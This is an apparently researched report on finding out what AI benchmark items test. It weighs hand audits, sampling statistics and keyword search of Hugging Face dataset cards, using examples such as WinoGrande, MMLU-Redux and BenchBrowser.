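# Finding out what benchmark items test: the limits of hand audits and keyword search, and the alternatives

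## Benchmark items, dataset cards and the question of what an item tests

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, with a method for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Each question or task, together with its expected answer or scoring rule, is an item. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and lawmakers now rely on benchmarks too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in its provisions on the accuracy of high-risk systems and on deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

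People usually quote a benchmark score under a short name such as "reasoning" or "coding". Whether the name fits depends on the items, which the people quoting the score may never have seen. The link between name and items is even weaker for a suite, a collection of benchmarks that people run or report together. BIG-bench, for example, includes tasks on riddles, the Hindu religion and one-line Python programs. The obvious place to find out what a benchmark tests is its dataset card, a page published with the data that gives its purpose, source, format and tags.

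### Three items

An item from MathQA, a mathematics benchmark, gives two equations, x² + 2x − 24 = 0 and x² − 5x + 4 = 0, and asks which of five listed values of x satisfies both. The solutions are 4 and −6 for the first equation and 1 and 4 for the second, so the answer is 4. Most people who remember some school algebra can see what the item tests, although it contains neither the word "algebra" nor the word "quadratic".

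An item from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, asks for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A program runs the model's code against test cases. HumanEval's functions are in Python, so a correct answer is direct evidence of the model's ability in Python and much weaker evidence of its ability in any other language. This item appears in *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026), which presents a search tool for benchmark items.

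The third item, from WinoGrande, is harder to interpret. The *winogrande raw* listing on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, shows the item as stored. James slides down from a roof to a fence "because the _ is shorter". The model must fill the blank with "roof" or "fence", and the correct answer is "fence". The next row replaces "shorter" with "taller", which changes the answer to "roof". Each row contains only the sentence, two options and the answer, with no field for the skill being tested.

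*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) takes its design from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems that experts wrote to test common sense through pronoun resolution, which means working out what a pronoun refers to. In one problem, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it's too large", and the model has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues kept this structure but replaced the pronoun with a blank, and they collected about 44,000 problems from paid online workers. As Diddee and colleagues remark, the resulting items contain no statement that they test pronoun resolution. Someone looking for pronoun items would therefore have to recognise the pattern.

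The dataset card is little help in finding out what an item tests. Hugging Face's *WinoGrande* card describes a fill-in-a-blank task that "requires commonsense reasoning", but doesn't contain the word "pronoun". The card does mention the Winograd Schema Challenge, so a reader who already knows that test could work out the link to pronouns. The fields for supported tasks, reasons for building the dataset and known limitations all contain the placeholder "More Information Needed", and the spaces for example items are empty.

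The history does not settle what the items test either. Sakaguchi and colleagues worried that models could solve many such problems from statistical patterns, without any common sense. One problem they caught describes William on the beginners' climbing wall and Jason on the advanced one, then asks who was "very weak". A model can answer correctly by matching the negative word to the less flattering description. They filtered out items of this kind, which left 12,282. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) objects that many of the remaining sentences do not meet the criteria for a Winograd schema, and that one system reached 91.2% on the benchmark despite little progress in commonsense reasoning. *WinoWhat* (2025) treats the items as tests of common sense and sorts them by the kind involved. People who have read the items can therefore still disagree about whether the same item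 tests pronoun resolution, knowledge about roofs and fences, or sensitivity to word patterns.

### Constructs and facets

The ability or tendency that a benchmark is meant to measure is its construct. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, prefer the word "phenomenon", and distinguish the phenomenon from the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the expected answer. The claim that the task and metric measure the phenomenon needs a supporting argument, which can fail.

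Most constructs have parts, or facets. Programming, for example, includes using different languages and debugging, testing and explaining code. Content validity is how well the items represent all the important facets of the construct. Diddee and colleagues give the example of BIG-bench's Hindu Knowledge task, which tests the hierarchy of deities but leaves out the origins of the spiritual texts.

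A benchmark score can hide a model's weakness on a facet that has few or no items. Suppose a "programming" benchmark has 950 items in Python and 50 in Go, and a model solves 90% of the Python items and 20% of the Go items. Its score is (855 + 10) / 1,000, or 86.5%. If it failed every Go item, it would still score 85.5%. The score barely depends on how well the model does in Go, and readers can't tell this from the benchmark's name.

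Convergent validity is the degree to which tests of the same construct agree. Two benchmarks that measure the same construct should, for example, rank models in roughly the same order. Diddee and colleagues give the example of a model that excels at "reasoning" on the science questions of one benchmark, ARC, but might do badly at spotting inconsistencies in stories on another, FlawedFictions. Such a disagreement could mean that the benchmarks test different abilities under one name, or it could come from the scoring, or from chance when there are few items. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to look at what the items require.

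### Correct items and relevant items

People who inspect benchmarks ask at least three different questions and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

One question is whether the item is correct. The answer key may be wrong, or the instructions may leave out something the scoring requires. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, give the example of a prompt to "sort the records" where the test accepts only descending order by a secondary key that the prompt never mentions. They used a software agent to look for such faults and found major ones in 25.7% of the tasks it audited. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a similar procedure applied to the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. Agents gather evidence on each task, assign a defect label and, where they can, propose a repair.

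Another question is what the item tests, which one answers by starting from the item and looking for the skill. The sorting task with the unfair check is still recognisably a programming task, whereas people dispute what a right answer to the WinoGrande item about the roof proves, even though its answer key is good. The two questions overlap when an item only rewards guessing the author's unstated wishes, because the item is then, to that extent, a test of guessing.

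The last question is whether anything in the suite tests a given skill or topic. Here one starts from the skill or topic and looks for items that test it. One good item is enough to answer "yes", but answering "no" requires ruling out every item in the suite.

The rest of this report is about two questions, what an item tests and whether a suite contains anything that tests X. It covers correctness only where a method for answering them depends on it.

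### A team that needs Go

A team that plans to have a model write Go functions might see that the model scored well on "coding" in a benchmark suite, and want to know whether the suite tests writing Go functions at all.

The team first has to decide what counts as testing Go. A request for a Go function that merges two sorted lists clearly does. A multiple-choice question about Go's syntax requires knowledge of the language but no writing. A request for a function in whatever language the model prefers tests Go only if the model happens to choose it. Sensible people could draw the line in different places, and a team with other plans would draw it somewhere else. Diddee and colleagues give a similar example, in which one practitioner may use "coding ability" to mean Python syntax and another may use it to mean concurrency in Go (programs that do several things at once). They conclude that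 fixed documentation cannot keep up with such definitions.

Once the team has settled on a definition, it can judge a search by two measures:

- precision at k = (relevant items among the first k results) / k
- recall at k = (relevant items among the first k results) / (all relevant items in the suite)

Suppose the suite holds 10,000 items, of which 40 test writing functions in Go. The team runs a search and reads the first 20 results, 15 of which are relevant. Precision at 20 is 15/20, or 0.75. Recall at 20 is 15/40, or 0.375. Even a perfect search could not have raised recall above 0.5, because the team read only 20 results and there are 40 relevant items.

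Recall is harder to measure than precision. The team can work out precision by reading 20 items, but recall also requires the total number of relevant items, 40, which the team can be sure of only if somebody has checked all 10,000. The problem is worst when none of the first 20 results is relevant. Precision is then zero whether the suite contains no Go items or 40 that the search missed. A team that wants to report a gap therefore needs some evidence about recall, and high precision on other queries does not provide it.

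### The claim that older methods cannot scale

Real suites are larger than the one in the example. The database behind BenchBrowser holds about 70,000 items from some 20 benchmarks (Diddee and colleagues list 19, and in one place give a figure nearer 67,000 items). Wang and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which was only a sample because their budget was limited. Two of those benchmarks together hold about 2.8 million tasks, and the agent examined 200 from each.

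Diddee and colleagues write that manual auditing and "brittle keyword searches on dataset cards" both "cannot scale to the tens of thousands of items in modern suites". They offer their own tool, which searches the items by meaning, as a solution. Their claim about scale, which the following sections examine, is plausible, but the two works they cite for it give it little support.

For manual auditing they cite Bean and colleagues, who completed a careful manual review of 445 benchmark papers. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined its phenomenon, chose its task and scored the results. They did not go through the benchmarks item by item, so the review cannot show at what size an item-by-item audit becomes impossible.

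The paper cited for scale, *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (Ma, Shang and colleagues, 2025), is further from the subject because it deals with training data. Ma, Shang and colleagues try to pick, from a large pool of example instructions and responses, the small part that will most improve a model on a given task, by comparing the activity each example produces inside a model. They do not search dataset cards or audit a benchmark by hand in their experiments.

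Ma and colleagues compare their method with several others, including BM25, a standard keyword formula that ranks texts by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. They trained the model LLaMA2-13B on the 5% of examples that each method picked from a pool of one million. The model's average score across five benchmarks was 46.18 with BM25's selection and 46.65 with that of their own method. Three methods based on embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, led to scores between 45.02 and 45.86. The experiment measured how useful the chosen examples were for training, not whether they were relevant to a query, so it does not show that keyword search works for benchmarks. But it also gives no evidence that keyword matching fails with a million texts. Ma and colleagues object that BM25 may miss how a model processes a text internally,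 but they make the same objection to embeddings, which BenchBrowser uses.

Diddee and colleagues did not time a hand audit of a large suite or run queries against its dataset cards, so they measured neither failure. They did compare their tool with BM25, but they ran BM25 over the text of the items rather than the cards.

The phrase "cannot scale" also covers two problems. Each added item means more work for hand auditors, and if they note only whether an item concerns Go, the next team with a different question has to start again. Searching cards takes hardly any more work as items are added, because 70,000 items from 20 benchmarks come with only about 20 cards. If that search fails, the likelier reason is that the description leaves out what the searcher needs, as on the WinoGrande card, and this could happen even with a benchmark of 100 items. The next sections test the claim for each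 method separately, starting with hand audits.

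## Reading items by hand: procedure, cost, agreement and sampling

People have audited AI benchmarks by hand for years, in different ways. Some read the papers that introduce benchmarks, some read items to work out what they test, and others read items to check the answers. An audit of papers or answer keys may not address a team's question about Go at all.

### Reading papers about benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened the titles and abstracts. It removed articles that did not create a benchmark, that used audio or video, or whose main contribution was not the benchmark. This left 522 articles, which the team divided among 29 expert reviewers. The reviewers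 rejected 77 and coded the other 445.

To code each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about it, such as where the items came from and whether the task could plausibly measure the phenomenon. A second reviewer sorted the free-text answers into standard categories, and the first reviewer checked the sorting.

The list of questions confirms that the reviewers coded papers, not items. One question is about what a single item looks like, but another, about whether the data comes with labels such as topic or difficulty, includes the instruction "Do not look in the dataset". That was reasonable for a study of how researchers design and justify benchmarks, but the study therefore doesn't show what any particular item tests.

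To check reliability, two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers. Averaged over 30 questions, they gave the same answer 68.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.524. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. There are several versions. Bean and colleagues used Brennan and Prediger's, which assumes that guessing would spread answers evenly over the k possible options:

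kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Agreement varied widely between questions. Reviewers agreed on 95.1% of papers about whether scoring needs access to the model itself or only to its answers, but on only 31.7% about how closely the task resembles real use. They agreed on 53.7% about whether the paper explicitly defines its phenomenon, a yes-or-no question, with a kappa of 0.07. One of the review's main findings, that 78.2% of articles define their phenomenon, is based on that question. Two people answering "yes" at random 78% of the time would have agreed on about 66% of the papers. The double-coded sample is small, so the true agreement may be higher, but the 78.2% figure deserves some caution.

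The selection of papers is uncertain too. Bean and colleagues tested the model's screening on 50 random articles, and it kept 8 of the 9 that a person would have kept. But their manual audit also depends on a keyword search, which made the first and largest cut. They report no such test of that step, so nobody knows how many of the 43,925 articles it removed introduce a benchmark under another name, such as "dataset" or "test suite". Losses compound when a search has several steps. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, discuss lawsuits in which lawyers must find relevant documents in a large collection, and often apply a keyword search, a software screen and human review in turn. If the three steps have recalls of 70%, 80% and 75%, the whole process has a recall of 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Those numbers are illustrative, and Bean and colleagues may have lost far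 fewer papers.

### Reading items for what they test

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, read items by hand from four fairness benchmarks, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. The items are pairs of sentences that differ in some detail, such as the social group they mention. If a model treats the two sentences differently, researchers take that as a sign of stereotyping.

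Whether that inference holds depends on the pair. Suppose one sentence calls a poor immigrant lazy and the other calls a rich native lazy. A model that assigns the first sentence a higher probability might be responding to wealth, origin or both. Blodgett and colleagues catalogued such problems, including pairs that change more than one thing at once. They also found that the benchmarks often lack a clear account of what they measure, so readers can't always tell which stereotype an item is about or why preferring one sentence would be harmful.

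This kind of audit establishes what an item tests or, sometimes, that nobody can tell. The faulty pairs contain all the expected words, such as names of groups and the traits people ascribe to them, so anyone searching for items on stereotypes would find these pairs and might well count them as coverage.

### Reading items for errors

MMLU, for several years a standard test of what models know, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts read 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. The procedure is still a good example of careful reading, although MMLU is now too easy for leading models and software agents do much of the search for faulty items.

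Experts first decided whether a question was clear and complete, and then whether its options were. Next they decided how many options were correct and, if exactly one was, compared it with MMLU's answer key. They also searched the web for the question's exact wording. If they found the source, they considered its answer but could overrule it. Otherwise they looked for evidence in textbooks, on government websites and in similar places. They set aside questions they still could not resolve as needing more expertise.

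The experts found faults in 338 of the 5,700 questions, or 5.9%. Weighting each subject by its size gives an estimate of 6.49% for the whole of MMLU. The weighting is needed because the experts read 100 questions from each subject, but professional law has 1,534 questions in the full benchmark and virology has only 166. The 18 faulty law questions in the sample therefore represent about 276 in the full benchmark, and the 57 faulty virology questions represent about 95.

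Gema and colleagues had three experts read the questions in five of the more error-prone subjects and measured how well they agreed on whether each question had an error. They used Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from the labels people gave. Kappa was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. One likely reason is that an expert can derive the answer to a logic question, whereas many questions in virology and human sexuality depend on wording or on which source the expert trusts.

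For each question, the published data lists the type of error, the source, a corrected answer and a possible reason for the error. It has no field for skill or topic beyond MMLU's own subject heading. Someone who wanted to find the questions that involve reading a graph, for example, would have to read all 5,700 again.

### What a full reading would cost

To rate benchmark items by hand, Diddee and colleagues recruited 10 people with experience of language-processing research and paid each with a food order worth up to $20 for about an hour's work. The ratings covered 71 use cases, which are plain-language statements of what someone wants a model to do. For each use case, three of the raters judged whether each of the top 20 items that BenchBrowser returned was relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant.

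- judgments: 71 × 20 × 3 = 4,260
- time per judgment: (10 × 3,600 seconds) / 4,260 ≈ 8.5 seconds

Spending 8.5 seconds on an item is very fast. A person looking for Go can dismiss a biology question in that time, but some benchmarks in the database have much longer items, including questions about whole research papers. Even a short item can take a while if the reader has to solve it to see which skill it requires. The annotators may have skimmed, or "about an hour" may have been a loose description. But they were rating items that a search had already picked out. Someone reading a whole suite would mostly see irrelevant items, which are quicker to reject.

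It seems fair, then, to treat 8.5 seconds as an optimistic figure and a minute as a cautious one. Three readers for each of 70,000 items make 210,000 judgments:

- at 8.5 seconds each: about 490 hours
- at one minute each: 3,500 hours

Ten people working 40-hour weeks would need one to nine weeks, which would cost about $10,000 to $70,000 at $20 an hour. That is a lot to spend on one question about one suite, but a company about to build a product on the answer might find it worthwhile. The claim that manual auditing "cannot scale" to tens of thousands of items is too strong for a single use case.

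The case against reading every item by hand is much more convincing for a series of use cases, because 70,000 judgments about Go are of little help to a colleague who asks about medical ethics. Reading the whole suite for each of the 71 use cases in the BenchBrowser study would take about 35,000 hours at the faster pace. Even a small change in a definition can require more reading. If the Go team decides that multiple-choice questions about syntax count after all, someone has to go back through the rejected items to find them.

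Readers could save time by judging each item against many use cases in one reading. They would still have to make every judgment, and they could cover only use cases that somebody had already thought of. They could also record general properties of each item, such as its programming language, that might help later users. That amounts to labelling every item in advance, which has its own difficulties.

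Diddee and colleagues write that they kept the human evaluation in the BenchBrowser study small to keep it affordable. For a later experiment with 120 queries, they used an LLM judge, a language model that rates items, instead of human raters.

### Whether readers agree

A full reading would be worth less if the readers disagreed about what they had found. Diddee and colleagues report agreement among their three readers as Fleiss's kappa:

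kappa = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here P is the share of pairs of readers who gave an item the same label. Pe is the share expected by chance, which is the sum of the squared shares of the three labels. The mean rating is the average over labels, with relevant counted as 1, partially relevant as 0.5 and irrelevant as 0.

| Kind of use case | Example | Mean human rating | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
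| Topics | Law | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Skills | Creative writing | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Applications | Tips for winter gardening | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Use cases with a dedicated benchmark | Riddles | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| New ideas from practitioners | Matplotlib charts for research | 0.70 | 0.13 |

These values are low, but Fleiss's kappa can be low even when readers nearly always agree. Suppose readers label 95% of items relevant and 5% partially relevant. Two readers who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. If real readers agree 91.5% of the time, kappa is (0.915 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.1. The Brennan–Prediger formula gives 0.87 for the same ratings. Bean and colleagues chose that formula because the other versions are unreliable when most items get the same label. Their 0.524 therefore can't be compared with the values in the table. The 0.10 for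 topics, where the mean rating was 0.96, is little cause for concern.

For the practitioners' own ideas, however, the mean rating was 0.70, so chance agreement can be at most 0.58, its value if 70% of the ratings were "relevant" and 30% "irrelevant". A kappa of 0.13 then means that at most 0.58 + 0.13 × 0.42, or about 63%, of pairs of ratings matched. These use cases are also the ones most like what real users would type into a search tool.

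The annotators' comments illustrate their disagreements. For the use case "Learn Differential Equations", one item asks, in Spanish, for the antiderivative of (x + 1)(2x − 1). One annotator called it relevant because solving differential equations requires antiderivatives. Another replied that the item tests translation and mathematics, but not differential equations. For "Detecting emotional support in conversations", an item shows a group chat in which someone scolds colleagues for being late, and asks whether the emotion is negative, neutral or positive. One annotator thought that classifying sentiment was close enough to the use case for the item to be relevant. The other pointed out that recognising an emotion differs from recognising support.

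Both positions are reasonable in each case, and studying the items further would not settle the disagreement, because the annotators differ about the use case. Someone who wants a tutor for a first course in differential equations might accept the antiderivative, while someone testing a solver for engineers would not.

Diddee and colleagues reply that most of the disagreements were between "relevant" and "partially relevant", not between "relevant" and "irrelevant". They conclude that readers broadly agree on which items are in the right area but differ in how strict they are. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because it comes only from the topics, skills and applications, and for each of those the annotators rated the ten use cases on which the LLM judge had scored the tool highest. They must have seen few irrelevant items, and so had little opportunity to disagree about irrelevance.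 The analysis also leaves out the practitioners' ideas, where the low kappa is hardest to explain away. In the disputes that Diddee and colleagues print, one annotator gave a high rating and the other a low one.

How much the distinction between relevant and partially relevant items matters depends on how the ratings are used. Diddee and colleagues count both as successes when they measure the precision of their search, so disagreement over which of the two labels an item deserves does not affect that measure. But they count only relevant items when they compare how well a suite covers different facets, so the same disagreement changes that result.

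Lawyers' experience suggests that this is a general problem. According to Grossman and Cormack, an expert who reads an entire collection can expect about 65% recall and 65% precision when measured against a second expert's independent judgments. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75% on each. Benchmark items are shorter than most legal documents and may be easier to judge, but two groups of competent readers who each read every item would still produce somewhat different lists.

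### Reading a sample

Reading a sample of a benchmark's items works well for common kinds of item but less well for rare ones. Gema and colleagues learned about MMLU from 41% of its questions, much as pollsters learn about a country from a thousand people.

Let p be the share of relevant items in the suite. An item drawn at random is irrelevant with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n items drawn independently are all irrelevant is

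chance of missing the facet = (1 − p)^n

If 1% of items are relevant and the team reads 300, it has a chance of 0.99^300, or about 5%, of seeing none. One can also turn the formula round and ask how large p could be when a sample has contained no relevant items. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

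If a team reads n items and finds no hits, it can say with 95% confidence that the relevant share is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 items the limit is 1%, or 700 items in a suite of 70,000. A team that has read 300 items without seeing any Go therefore can't rule out several hundred Go items in the suite, which is more than enough for a decent test.

The formula treats each draw as independent, although a reader wouldn't pick the same item twice. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives the exact distribution for sampling without repeats. If a suite of N items contains R relevant ones, a sample of n items leaves out each relevant item with probability 1 − n/N, and a good approximation of the probability that it leaves out all of them is (1 − n/N)^R. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 50 relevant items among 70,000, this gives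 a sample of about 4,070, while the simpler formula gives 4,190, so about 4,100 is close enough. The table below applies the same reasoning to other sample sizes, with three readers for each item.

| Items read, none of them relevant | Relevant items that 70,000 may still contain | Reading time at 8.5 seconds | Reading time at one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 700 | 2 hours | 15 hours |
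| 1,000 | about 210 | 7 hours | 50 hours |
| 4,100 | about 50 | 29 hours | 205 hours |
| 70,000 | 0 | 490 hours | 3,500 hours |

All of this assumes that readers recognise every relevant item they read. If they recognise only 75%, as Grossman and Cormack suggest for a majority of three readers, the 700 in the first row becomes about 930, and the 0 in the last row is no longer certain.

MMLU-Redux shows the same limit in practice. Its experts read 100 questions on medical genetics and 100 on prehistory and found no errors in either set. MMLU has only those 100 questions on medical genetics, but it has 324 on prehistory, and as many as eight of the 224 unread questions could be faulty.

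A team is more likely to find relevant items if it samples more heavily where it expects them. Webber notes that dividing a collection into parts and sampling each separately makes the estimate more accurate if the parts differ in how much relevant material they hold. For Go, a team would read many items from the programming benchmarks and few from a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. But it would then be choosing where to look based on the benchmarks' names and descriptions, which may be misleading. InfoBench, which tests whether models follow detailed instructions, has at least one item set in a programming job interview. A team that skipped the general benchmarks would miss items like that.

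When a facet is less rare, a sample gives a rough estimate of its size. If a team reads 1,000 random items and finds 5 about Go, its best estimate is that 0.5% of the suite, or 350 items, is about Go, with a 95% confidence interval of about 110 to 810. That may be enough to decide whether the suite has substantial coverage of Go, but not to find out how well a model writes Go, because the team has located only 5 of the estimated 350 items.

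### Sampling what a search left out

Sampling is more useful when combined with a search. The search finds relevant items, and a random sample of the items it did not return lets a team estimate how many it missed. The team needs this evidence about recall before it can report a gap.

Webber sets out the calculation. Split the suite into the N₁ items that the search returned and the N₀ that it did not. Draw n₁ items at random from the first group and n₀ from the second, and count the relevant ones in each sample, r₁ and r₀. Then

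- relevant items found ≈ N₁ × r₁/n₁
- relevant items missed ≈ N₀ × r₀/n₀
- recall ≈ found / (found + missed)

In the Go team's search from the previous section, the suite held 10,000 items, 40 of them relevant, and the team found 15 of those by reading the first 20 results. To estimate recall, it needs to estimate only how many relevant items are among the other 9,980, where there are actually 25. Suppose it reads a random 300 of the unread items. Each relevant item in the sample then represents 9,980/300, or about 33, relevant items in the remainder. The estimated recall is 100% with no hits, 31% with one and 18% with two, so a sample of this size cannot produce the true value of 37.5%.

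The most likely result is that the sample contains none of the 25 missed items. The chance of this is (1 − 300/9,980)^25, or about 47%, and the team would then wrongly conclude that its search had found everything. An honest report would add that, by the rule of three, no hits in 300 still allows up to about 100 missed items, so recall could be anywhere from about 13% to 100%.

Webber warns of this and of the perverse incentive it creates. People who evaluate their own search and report only a single best estimate look better with a smaller sample, because it is less likely to contain an item they missed. He also shows that the estimate can be too high on average. In his example, a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves 3,000 relevant ones among the other 100,000. True recall is 25%, but with 100 documents sampled from each group, the average estimate is 31%. He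 recommends reporting an interval instead of a single number, and tests several ways of calculating one.

The screening step in Bean and colleagues' review shows how wide such an interval can be. The model rejected 1,667 of 2,189 articles. In the check on 50 articles, it had rejected 40, one of them wrongly. If that rate held for all 1,667 rejected articles, about 42 of them were suitable, and the screening had a recall of about 91%. But one error in 40 is also compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of 13%, which would mean about 220 lost articles and a recall of only 67%.

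Even a large random sample can give a poor estimate of recall. Grossman and Cormack complain that vendors of legal software describe a random sample of 2,400 documents as having a margin of error of 2 percentage points. That margin applies to the share of relevant documents in the whole collection, and the margin for recall can be several times as large because only the relevant documents in the sample can be used to estimate it. If a suite of 70,000 items had 50 relevant ones, a sample of 2,400 would contain one or two of them on average.

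Another approach uses the overlap between several searches to estimate how many relevant items they all missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies it to document reviews in which software chooses what people read next. The statistician Anne Chao developed the estimator for animal populations in which some animals are harder to catch than others. In its simplest form, the number of items never seen is roughly f₁²/(2 × f₂), where f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If three different searches together find 30 relevant items, 12 of them in only one search and 9 in exactly two, the estimate is 144/18, or 8 missed items. In simulated reviews, stopping rules based on such estimates reduced the amount of reading while keeping recall high.

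The method has a weakness when applied to benchmark items, because several searches can miss the same items for the same reason. The WinoGrande items, for example, do not contain the word "pronoun", so three keyword searches for pronoun items would all miss them, and the overlap between the searches would not show that they exist. A random sample avoids this problem because every item has the same chance of being read.

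### What readers notice

Gema and colleagues' experts were looking for errors in MMLU, but they also found that its professional law questions depend on US law and its accounting questions on US practice, usually with no mention of the country. A virology question refers to "the Latino population" as though every reader lived in the United States. The reliance on US law matters more to a German law firm than the error rate, because a model's high score in professional law may be a poor guide to its performance on German law.

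This would be hard to find with a search, because the evidence is something the items leave out. Someone would have to suspect the problem before they could think of a query for it, but a reader with the right background can notice it without suspecting anything beforehand. The same is true of the sentence pairs in the fairness benchmarks, which look relevant until someone asks what a model's preference between them would prove.

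Reading items can also show people that their own question is vague. One use case in the BenchBrowser study was "Identifying the underlying concept for a given set of items", which Diddee and colleagues had shortened from the description of a BIG-bench task about finding what unites several seemingly unrelated things. One retrieved item was a biology question asking which of several facts does not support a theory about the origin of mitochondria. One annotator marked it relevant, but another objected that, on so broad a reading, practically any item about a subject would qualify. Diddee and colleagues concluded that the short version had led annotators to form their own narrow interpretations.

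A team that reads a few dozen items before searching will probably find borderline cases early, when they are still easy to resolve. It can decide, for example, whether a multiple-choice question about Go syntax counts, write the decision down, and give the same rule to every later reader or to a model.

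## Searching dataset cards: what the descriptions record and what they leave out

Before reading any items, a team would normally look at a benchmark's description, which on Hugging Face is the dataset card. The site has over a million public datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. That is too many cards to read, so the team has to search for the promising ones.

### What a card contains and how a search uses it

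A card is a text file named README.md, which the site displays on the dataset's main page. Hugging Face's *Create a dataset card* explains that the page's owner creates the file. The owner may be the benchmark's author or someone who uploaded a copy. An older version of Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* tells card writers to put "More Information Needed" in any field they can't complete, which is probably why the WinoGrande card has placeholders.

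The file starts with metadata, such as the licence, language and size, along with tags that help people discover the dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*. The rest is free text, for which the Hugging Face community has a template. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) lists the template's five sections: the dataset's description, its structure, its creation, considerations for using it, and additional information such as the citation. The template has a place for the tasks the dataset supports and for a typical item, but not for a breakdown of the items by skill or topic.

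A query can match a dataset's name, its tags or the text of its card. *From Intent to Improvement* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's own search as literal string matching. The search returns datasets, not individual items. Users can browse a dataset's rows in the site's viewer, but only one dataset at a time.

### How much people fill in

Yang and colleagues examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a card file, but nearly half of the files were empty, so only 30.9% had a card with any text. Those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among datasets with text on their cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. A famous benchmark will therefore probably have a reasonably full card, but a small specialised benchmark, which might be the only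 one with Go items, is less likely to have one.

In December 2025, Wilson, Mair and colleagues collected the metadata of 554,300 Hugging Face datasets for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Only 12.9% had a task tag and 10.2% a language tag, so filtering by task excludes about 87% of the datasets, including any relevant ones that lack the tag. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, found no README file for 34.7% of the 3,338 datasets in its sample. Neither study repeats the 2023 measurement, so it is unclear whether cards have become more complete.

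Card writers also give much more space to some subjects than to others. On the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, description and structure took up 36.2% and 33.6% of the text, while the section on social impact, biases and limitations took up 2.1%. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked 100 popular datasets on four sites and found recommended uses for 62 and uses to avoid for two. This matters to anyone looking for gaps, because a sentence such as "this benchmark has no Go items" belongs in the limitations section, which card writers keep short.

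The design of the site also affects what gets recorded. Rondina and colleagues found summary statistics for all 25 datasets they checked on OpenML, which builds such statistics into its pages, and for none of the 25 they checked on Hugging Face. If a site generated a list of the skills that a benchmark's items require, many more benchmarks would presumably have one.

### One description for thousands of items

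Even a full card describes the benchmark as a whole. Diddee and colleagues give the example of a "poetry" benchmark that may never test for haiku. Its card would be accurate, but someone searching for haiku still wouldn't know whether to open the benchmark. BIG-bench's Hindu Knowledge task has the same problem. Its name and description match a query about Hindu texts, but a reader has to check the items to find that they don't cover the texts' origins.

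The WinoGrande card is easier to fix. Its items share one structure, so adding "pronoun resolution" to the card would help people find all of them. No single phrase can do this for a poetry benchmark with a few haiku among its sonnets and limericks. The card's author would have to list every form of poem, and that list wouldn't help someone who might want to search by theme, metre or language.

The Go query shows both kinds of failure. If the search matches any run of letters, "go" also returns names containing "algorithm", "category" or "Google". Matching whole words removes those but leaves the board game and the ordinary verb. "Golang", another name for the programming language, is unambiguous but misses every card that only uses "Go". The language tags don't help, because they are codes for human languages.

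Suppose these problems are solved, and the team wants to search the suite from the first section, which has 10,000 items across 20 benchmarks. Of the 40 items about writing Go functions, 30 are in a coding benchmark of 2,000 items, whose card lists Go among its languages. The other 10 are in a benchmark of general instructions, whose card does not mention programming.

- The search finds the coding benchmark, which holds 30 of the 40 relevant items, a recall of 75%.
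- Only 30 of that benchmark's 2,000 items, or 1.5%, are relevant, so the team still has to pick them out. At 8.5 seconds an item, this takes one reader just under five hours, compared with about 24 hours for the whole suite.
- If the card had "several programming languages" instead of a list, the search would find nothing, although the items would be exactly the same.

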